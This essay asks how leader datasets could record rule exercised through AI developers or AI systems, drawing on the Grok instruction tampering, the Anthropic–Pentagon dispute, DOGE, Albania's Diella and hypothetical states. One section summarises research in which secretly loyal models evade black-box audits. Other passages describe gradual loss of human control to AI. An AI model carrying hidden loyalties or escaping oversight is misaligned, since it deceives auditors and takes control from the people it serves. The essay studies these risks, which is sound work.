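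A change to a chatbot's instructions can take effect within hours. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI said in a statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

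xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that somebody had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It did not name the person. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident the company published Grok's instructions.

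So one person inside a company could change a public system's political answers without retraining it. There is no evidence that xAI's leaders ordered the May change, or that it altered any government decision. Users noticed it quickly because the answers were obviously out of place. An edit that affected only questions about a particular minister might have lasted longer.

A developer has less control over a system that runs on its customer's side. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best description of such an arrangement. It concerns the AI company Anthropic and its model Claude. The Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) uses a version named Claude Gov.

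| Means of control | Grok on X, May 2025 | Claude Gov in the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | xAI | Anthropic |
| Changes after release | xAI can change the instructions at any time | Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model |
| Updates | xAI decides | Anthropic trains a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it |
| Access | xAI can switch the service off | Anthropic cannot shut a deployed model down |
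| Logs | xAI runs the service and can keep them | Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts |

Training is therefore Anthropic's main technical means of controlling Claude Gov. A coder who wants to know whether a developer could rule through a system should first find out who runs it. Knowing that a contract forbids certain uses is not enough, because the developer may be unable to tell whether the customer is complying.

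### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

Outsiders would probably struggle to find a secret loyalty by questioning the system. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied test models that encouraged harmful acts when these would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to bring it out. Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning methods, with 30 answers for each model and method, and varied what the auditor knew beforehand.

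| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0 per cent |
| The model might be secretly loyal to somebody | 0 per cent |
| As above, and when the loyalty appears | 0 per cent |
| The model might be secretly loyal, and to whom | 0 to 17 per cent, depending on model and method |

Finding no hits in 30 answers would alone be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, but every model and method gave the same result. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either. Even when the auditor knew whom the loyalty served and when it appeared, ordinary models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. Inspecting the training data worked better. A monitoring system could pick out the examples that had taught the loyalty, though less precisely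 when they were a small share of the data.

An earlier experiment also suggests that access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

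Lamerton and Roger's models were small and had a narrow loyalty. A loyalty broad enough to help someone govern a country would have to affect a model's behaviour in many more situations, which might give auditors more chances to detect it. There is also no evidence that any company has put a secret loyalty into a product. But the results do limit what a coder can infer from a clean audit. The people best placed to find a secret loyalty work for the company that might have put it there. The Department of Defense evaluates Claude with prompts that resemble real tasks, and such tests could miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

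### Who led the Department of Government Efficiency?

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. Musk was its public face. Trump told Congress in March that Musk headed it, and Musk had boasted of dismantling USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. If Musk exercised the powers of a senior officer of the government, the Constitution's Appointments Clause required the Senate to confirm him, which it had not done.

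The government denied that Musk led DOGE. Amy Gleason, its acting administrator, declared in court on 14 March 2025 that she oversaw its staff and reported to the White House chief of staff. She said Musk did not work there and that neither of them reported to the other. The blog emptywheel reproduces her declaration and points out that it conflicts with other claims about DOGE, some sworn and some made by Gleason herself. Justice Department lawyers and the White House also told judges that Musk had no real power to direct cuts and dismissals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight*.

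Judges have disagreed about Musk's role. Four days after Gleason's declaration, Judge Theodore Chuang found that Musk's part in dismantling USAID had probably violated the Appointments Clause. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it also deprived Congress of its authority to decide whether to close an agency it had created. Later that month an appeals court suspended Chuang's order because it thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser carrying out the president's policies.

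The obvious way to resolve the disagreement was to question Musk under oath. In February 2026, Chuang ordered Musk and two former USAID officials to testify, writing that there was "no alternative" (Bravender, 2026, *Judge orders Musk deposition over DOGE's agency takedown*). The plaintiffs wanted to ask when Musk and the others had taken up their roles and what Musk's role had been. An appeals court then blocked Musk's deposition. Courts can usually obtain better evidence than coders, but in this case they have not yet heard from the central witness.

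In a separate case, Judge Tanya Chutkan ruled in 2026 that nonprofit groups could go on arguing that the head of DOGE had exercised the power of a cabinet officer without confirmation (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser*). The government had argued that the Appointments Clause does not apply to an office that Congress never created. Chutkan rejected this because it would let a president avoid Senate confirmation by setting up offices himself, according to HRD's *Federal court greenlights legal challenge to DOGE's sweeping federal authority*. A coder who looked only at formal posts would similarly miss power exercised outside them. Chutkan ruled only that the groups' allegations were legally sufficient, and has not decided whether they are true.

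Even if Musk did lead DOGE, he was not the effective ruler of the United States. Leading one office, however destructive, is far from controlling the government, and his position depended on the president's support. In June 2025, after leaving the government, Musk publicly attacked Trump's budget bill, but Congress passed it and Trump signed it on 4 July. The case is also weak evidence about AI developers. Musk ran one, xAI, but his influence over DOGE came from Trump, and nobody has shown that it came from the government's dependence on xAI's systems.

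### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense is closer to the scenario, because it concerned who decides how the government may use an AI system. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

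Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He said that the Department of Defense had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he would exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Department of Defense and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic.

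The department did not get the unrestricted use of Claude it had asked for, and Anthropic did not manage to keep both its restrictions and its customer. But the department was in the stronger position on the question of who governs, because it could turn to other companies.

Hegseth overstated Anthropic's power by calling it a "veto". Anthropic could only withhold its own product, and the department could still use another company's, whereas a general with a veto over surveillance could stop the government from carrying it out. Withholding Claude would have much the same effect as a veto if Claude were the only system able to do the work, or if every developer refused. We can therefore learn little from the dispute about a government that has a single indispensable supplier.

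One of the department's complaints would be more serious evidence of control. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had claimed an approval role in the operational decision chain. If officers had to ask a company for permission during a battle, its leaders would have real authority over part of the war. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage restrictions. Michael later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Nothing in the order suggests that any officer made such a call.

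The courts have since reached different results under two laws. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that the company could not disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the government had largely abandoned its claim to the contrary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design future restrictions into Claude. The majority said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

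The two findings are compatible, since a company that cannot alter a deployed model can still decide how to train the next one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that a company that enforces its limits openly does not pose the sort of danger the statute covers. Her distinction is useful to a coder because officials can refuse a contract over a restriction only if they know about it.

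Joel Thayer sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair concern about dependence, and the six months allowed for phasing out Claude suggest that replacing it was not trivial. But a military that is uncertain about a supplier is still far from being governed by it.

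On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The court's decision will settle whether the department acted lawfully, but it will not change who prevailed in February.

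### Signs that a developer rules

The kinds of evidence that identify patrons also apply to AI developers, with some changes. Each sign below has an innocent explanation that a coder would need to rule out.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government decisions change soon after the developer changes its system | The new version gives better advice | The changes favour the company's leaders and officials cannot explain them |
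| Ministers consult the company before they act | They need technical help | They consult it about appointments or taxes and drop plans it dislikes |
| Officials give up attempts to change supplier | Changing is expensive | Those who persist lose their posts against the president's wishes |
| The army or treasury cannot work without the system | Ordinary dependence on a supplier | The company threatens to withdraw it unless unrelated policies change |
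| Only the company can test the system or read its logs | Commercial secrecy | It refuses an independent inspection after suspicious decisions |

Changes to a system are especially useful because they show what happens when the developer's wishes change and the official's may not have. Suppose two ministries handle similar applications for import licences and each approves 60 in 100, but only one uses a developer's system. After an update, the system recommends approving only 20 in 100. Approvals fall to 24 at the ministry that uses the system and to 56 at the other. The fall of 4 at the other ministry suggests that approvals would have fallen by about 4 without the update, so the update probably accounts for about 32 of the fall of 36 at the ministry that uses the system.

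This comparison would be good evidence that the ministry follows the system. It would not show whether the minister could have refused, or whether anybody at the company intended the result. To find out, a coder would need the company's internal messages, or a case of an official who resisted and was punished. The comparison also fails if every ministry uses the same system, which is when a developer would have the most power.

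Outsiders can see few of these signs without help. In both American disputes, much of the detailed evidence became public through lawsuits. A president who quietly obeyed a developer would give nobody a reason to sue, and the developer might hold the only copies of the logs.

### Lobbyists, suppliers and advisers

A company that persuades a minister to relax a rule on data centres has lobbied successfully. Even if it spent a great deal of money, the minister could have refused, and he still makes his other decisions himself. Coders would have more reason to suspect that the company rules through him if it got its way in several unrelated policy areas, particularly if it prevailed whenever he resisted.

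A company gains bargaining power when a government depends on its products. An air force that flies one manufacturer's aircraft needs its spare parts, yet nobody would list the manufacturer's chief executive as the country's ruler. The dependence becomes relevant to a leader dataset when the company uses it to decide matters outside the contract, such as who becomes defence minister. The time the government would need to replace the supplier is a rough measure of the danger. A threat to withdraw a system is much weaker if the government could replace the system in a month than if it would need five years, especially in wartime.

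An AI system may advise an official on everything he does, which makes advice harder to separate from rule. The shadow-director test requires habitual obedience and excludes professional advice. To identify a developer as the ruler, the coder also has to show that people at the company chose the outcomes. If a lazy president signs whatever his AI system drafts, but nobody at the company tries to influence the drafts, he has lost real authority but the developer has not gained it. The coder would then have to ask whether the system itself was deciding.

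A coder should therefore override the default rule only if the developer's people have steered several important decisions and could stop or punish an official who refused. Openly refusing to sell a product for certain uses does not meet this standard.

### Whose name goes in the dataset?

If the evidence clearly showed that the head of a company was the effective ruler, coders for a dataset such as Archigos could make an exception and list that person, since leader datasets already include people without a public post.

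Often, though, the evidence would point to the company without showing who in it was in charge. The chief executive may answer to a board, or to an owner who controls most of the votes. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. The Grok incident suggests that even a single employee can change a system without senior approval. A coder would have to repeat the inquiry into title and power within the company, with fewer published sources.

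A dataset that requires one person per country could not list a board or a company. Coders using Chatterton and colleagues' format could mark several directors as joint de facto leaders, but would still have to name each one. If the coder cannot identify them, the best entry would keep the official's name, mark it as highly uncertain and name the company in a note. A better long-term solution may be to add a category for companies, similar to Bell's indirect military junta, so that researchers could find such cases without having to name a ruler.

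## Could coders recognise an AI system as the ruler?

Archigos does not allow coders to enter an AI system as the ruler, because Goemans and colleagues define the effective leader as "the person that de facto exercised power". If a president signs whatever his AI system drafts and nobody at the company that made it steers the drafts, the coder would have to keep the president's name or leave a gap.

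Widening the definition would not be enough, because the other variables are also designed for humans. Archigos records leaders' gender, dates of birth and death, and fate after losing power. Most of these variables don't apply to software, which nobody can exile or imprison.

It is also unclear when a system's time in power would begin and end. A human ruler who changes their mind is still the same person, but if a developer replaces one version of a system with another that recommends different policies, a coder could record either a new ruler or a change of policy under the same ruler. If five ministries each run a copy with different instructions, a coder could count one ruler or five.

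### Whose aims does the system serve?

When a government follows an AI system's recommendations, outsiders can't easily tell whose aims the system serves. Suppose a president approves an AI-drafted plan to close half the country's rural hospitals. She may have told the system to cut health spending by a fifth, in which case she made the decision and the system did the work of a budget office. Or the head of the company that trained the system may have wanted the closures because he owns private clinics, and secretly made the system loyal to him to get them. He would then be a hidden patron like any other.

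It is also possible that nobody wanted the closures. The system may have produced them from its training and data, and the president may have signed because she no longer had staff who could work out an alternative. Only in this case might the system itself be ruling, and one hospital plan would not be enough to show it. By the standard coders apply to people, the system's outputs would have to settle the most important matters across the government, including the army and the choice of ministers, and prevail when the president wanted something else.

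An AI system would not need to want anything to count as the ruler. Dahl's definition of power, that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do, does not mention A's intentions. But the definition is too broad when applied to objects, because it would also cover the formulas many governments use to raise pensions each year in line with prices or wages. Such a formula determines huge sums of spending and ministers usually accept the result, yet nobody thinks it governs the country, because people wrote it, they know roughly what it will do, and parliament can repeal it. An AI system's makers often can't predict what it will recommend on matters they never considered, so its decisions are harder to trace to a person. A coder would therefore need to know above all whether the government could still abandon the system, as it could a formula.

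### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their governments without a coup and without any AI system seeking power. They say states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They think this dependence may matter even more than elections. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse his orders.

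AI could make states less dependent on people. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to the public. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers. Laws drafted by AI might become too complex for citizens to understand without AI.

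Nobody would have to plan this. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper and faster, or because rival states had adopted it. Politicians would still appear to make the decisions, but would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. Their decisions would resemble those of the badly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The economy and culture would be under similar pressure, and changes in one area could speed up changes in another. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying against limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through many small and apparently sensible decisions, until people would lose their livelihoods if the systems were switched off.

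If this happened, a coder would have no coup date to record and perhaps no single system to name. A state might use hundreds of systems from competing companies, none of which prevailed over the others. It might be most accurate to say that nobody ruled, which leader datasets are not designed to record.

Dating the change would be difficult even with a single system. Suppose it settles a tenth of a government's important decisions at the start of 2030 and the share rises steadily to nine tenths by the start of 2038. A coder who thinks ruling means settling half of them would date the system's rule from the start of 2034, while one who requires three quarters would date it from the middle of 2036. No event in either year would show which coder was right.

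Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out much of politics. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, so in their account society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so that some trends stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not.

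Jedlička is surely right that many people would resist, but they are less certain to succeed. He draws on the history of earlier technologies, but in most of those cases governments and employers still needed the people who objected. His argument does suggest that coders would have open disagreements to observe, because resistance leads to them.

Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might do better. Coders would not need to settle this, because leader datasets list good and bad rulers alike. The reply also guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. If that guess is right, coders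 should worry more about deliberate seizures of power, whether by people or by AI systems, than about a slow drift.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for instance, chooses where to go although she cannot fly the aircraft. A government might similarly set the aims and leave AI to find the means. Whoever set the aims would then have a good claim to be the ruler, if they could still change those aims and would notice if the systems stopped pursuing them.

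### Albania's AI minister

In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public procurement. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Parliament approved Rama's new government on 18 September. AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no staff, budget or building of its own. The government never named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who is.

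So far, Diella resembles a figurehead much more than a ruler, and it may not have made any decisions yet. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard online service with a human face and a name.

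Anti-corruption prosecutors allege that officials at AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella, took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged several people, including the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj. There is no sign that anyone used Diella for this. But if a system like Diella actually chose the winning bids, corrupt officials who controlled it could steer a contract to a friend and attribute the choice to the software. The avatar said in its recorded speech to parliament that it had no ambitions or personal interests, but even if that is true of the software, the people who run it may have them.

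Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Rama has described Diella, half jokingly, as his daughter and "very loyal to her father". A system loyal to the prime minister would increase his power instead of taking it from him. The actor Anila Bisha, who gave Diella its face and voice, has sued to have it suspended as a minister, saying she agreed only to the digital assistant. Her lawsuit and the opposition's case support Jedlička's view that people will resist. But a minister with a face is easier to object to than software that a ministry buys without much publicity.

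### The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser

The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system a lesser title but potentially wider influence. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* lists its tasks as supporting these bodies' decisions and analysing those decisions in real time.

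The UAE government also wants to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of government sectors and operations within two years. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed oversees this work and that the minister of cabinet affairs chairs its taskforce. The prime minister has renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. The council reviews policies and legislation and sends recommendations to the cabinet, whose members are all people except its AI adviser.

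None of this shows how often ministers follow the system's advice, or whether they could still work without it. If they nearly always followed it, a coder would then have to find out who chose its data and instructions. The 2025 announcement is better evidence about the country's human leaders. Sheikh Mohammed said he was making the changes after consulting the president and with his approval, which suggests the president could have refused.

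### How readily people defer

The best evidence on deference to AI concerns people with much less power than presidents. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent.

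About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word, and a few later regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

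Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they used Claude to classify the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a fairly loose check because there were only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. A patient who follows her doctor's advice defers to him, though she may be getting what she wants, as may a president who takes good advice. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. A president's satisfaction with an AI adviser would therefore be poor evidence that she was still making her own decisions.

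From 2014 to 2019, Poland's government job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into groups, as GISWatch describes. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, each piece of information received a score from 0 to 8, and the result determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could overrule the system, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most had no time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

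The clerks' low override rate is evidence of the labour ministry's power over them at least as much as of their faith in software. The ministry wanted more uniform decisions, and clerks who accepted the computer's results provided them. The government also later scrapped the system. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the computer ruled the job centres.

This evidence shows that a right to overrule a system can give someone very little control if they have no time to use it or would have to justify using it. None of it shows an AI system ruling a state.

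### Why approval rates mislead

Coders cannot measure an AI adviser's power just by counting how often officials approve its recommendations. An official who approves 99 per cent of 1,000 recommendations may do whatever the system recommends, or the system may nearly always recommend what she would have done anyway. To tell these apart, someone has to record her own view before she sees the advice. The next table compares two invented officials with the same approval rate.

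| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Her own view differs at first | 200 | 10 |
| She then switches to the system's view | 190 | 0 |
| She approves in the end | 990 | 990 |
| Share of all decisions that the advice changed | 19 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Share of contested decisions that the advice changed | 95 per cent | 0 per cent |

Official A agrees with the system from the start in 800 cases and gives way in 190 of the other 200. Official B never gives way, so the government would have made the same 1,000 decisions without the advice. The approval rate does not show this difference.

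Psychologists use the same before-and-after method in experiments on advice. When the answer is a number, they can also measure how far the advice moves a person. Suppose an official would spend 100 million on schools, the system recommends 140 million, and she settles on 130 million. She has moved 30 million of the 40 million between them, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. In some experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, while in others they stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. These results do not support a simple rule about how people treat such advice.

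Even the 95 per cent would not prove that Official A had stopped thinking, because the system may have given her good reasons to change her mind. One way to check is to give her some recommendations with serious errors. If she approves 18 out of 20 of them, she is probably not examining the advice. It also matters whether the 190 cases concerned road repairs or the choice of ministers.

The system may also have adapted to the official. If the developer trains it on her past approvals, it will learn to propose what she is likely to accept. Her views would then shape its recommendations before she saw them, just as Friedrich's diplomats anticipated Parliament's reactions. Official B's near-perfect agreement with the system could therefore be a sign of her power over it.

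A coder would also need to know whether the official could refuse the system's advice, replace the system and govern without it. An official could have one of these powers without the others. A president might be free to reject any single recommendation but have no other supplier, or be able to change supplier but have no staff left who could run a ministry by themselves. If the system broke down for a month and the government kept paying pensions and commanding its army, the government did not yet depend on it. If the president tried to reject a budget but had to sign it because nobody could write another, her right to refuse had little practical effect.

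### A coding sheet

Leader datasets could record such cases without treating software as a person. A coding sheet with seven entries would be enough.

| Entry | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Nominal head | The person who formally holds the highest executive office |
| Effective ruler | A person, several people, or "no person identified" |
| Kind of controller | The officeholder, another person, a person acting through an AI system, an AI system that no person steers, or unknown |
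| Evidence | Disagreements and who prevailed, with sources |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low |
| Start-date range | The earliest and latest plausible dates |
| Can control be reversed? | Whether the nominal head could take control back, and how long it would take |

The sheet would also work for ordinary cases of hidden rule. Coders could give Deng's start date as a range, from December 1978 to June 1981, instead of a single disputed day, and could record lower confidence for Kaczyński than for Deng.

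In three hypothetical states, the president approves nearly everything an AI system recommends. In Norland, the system is a useful adviser. In Estavia, the founder of the company that makes the system governs through it. In Merrow, the system decides policy and nobody controls it. The next table shows the entries a coder could make with full access to each government and company.

| Entry | Norland | Estavia | Merrow |
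|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal head | President Lind | President Costa | President Mensah |
| Effective ruler | President Lind | Vera Holt, the company's founder | No person identified |
| Kind of controller | The officeholder | A person acting through an AI system | An AI system that no person steers |
| Evidence | She rejected its defence budget, and ministries ran without it for a month | Her messages show that she chose the budget cuts, and a minister who resisted lost his post against the president's wishes | The president rejected two budgets but had to sign them, and a search of the company's records found nobody who had chosen their contents |
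| Confidence | High | High | Moderate |
| Start-date range | 4 May 2034, her first day in office | March 2034 to January 2035 | 2033 to 2037 |
| Can control be reversed? | She never lost it | Yes, in about three years, with another supplier | Perhaps, after many years of training staff |

Merrow has the widest range of dates because the government lost control gradually. Officials last wrote a budget without the system in 2033, and in 2037 the president first found that she could not reject one. Estavia's range runs from the signing of the army's contract with the company to the minister's dismissal. Confidence is lower for Merrow than for Estavia because a coder can find a message in which somebody gives an order, but can never be sure they have found every message.

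### What outsiders could not fill in

An outside coder could always name the nominal head. In Norland, the coder could probably fill in most of the rest too, because the rejected defence budget and the month without the system would be public. The coder would not have the president's private first opinions, but could manage without them.

Coders might be unable to tell Estavia and Merrow apart. In both, the public would see a president sign what an AI system recommends, perhaps after some unexplained changes of mind. The company would hold the messages and training records that showed whether Holt had chosen the policies. Questioning the system might not help, since auditors who could only chat with test models failed to find the models' hidden aims. Without a leak or a court case, the coder should enter "unknown" as the controller type for both countries, with a low confidence rating.

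Coders would also struggle to tell whether control could be reversed. Officials in Merrow might believe they could switch the system off and learn otherwise only when they tried. They would have good reason not to try, because a failed attempt could stop pensions and salaries. Outsiders could get only a rough idea from signs such as whether the finance ministry still employed people who had written a budget.

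### Why every row should have a human name

Every row should name a person, even if the coder thinks an AI system is ruling. For Merrow, the coder should list President Mensah as nominal head and record next to her name that they have identified no effective ruler. Listing her as the effective ruler would repeat the mistake of listing President Peynado in place of Trujillo. Researchers who need an unbroken series of names could use hers for the years coded this way, while those who study real power could leave those years out.

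Kristaqi argues that a specific person should be legally responsible for any decisions Diella makes. A leader dataset does not assign legal responsibility, but if coders listed only an AI system as the ruler, they would leave out the person who signed the orders and might have been able to refuse.

The strongest reason not to code an AI system as the ruler is that coders might overlook a person who controls it. AI systems have developers, owners and operators, any of whom might be steering the outputs, and a coder without access to their records can't rule this out. If Merrow's government were secretly following a company's owner, he would want people to believe that the system made its own decisions. An entry naming the system as ruler would help him by giving later coders a reason to stop looking for a person.
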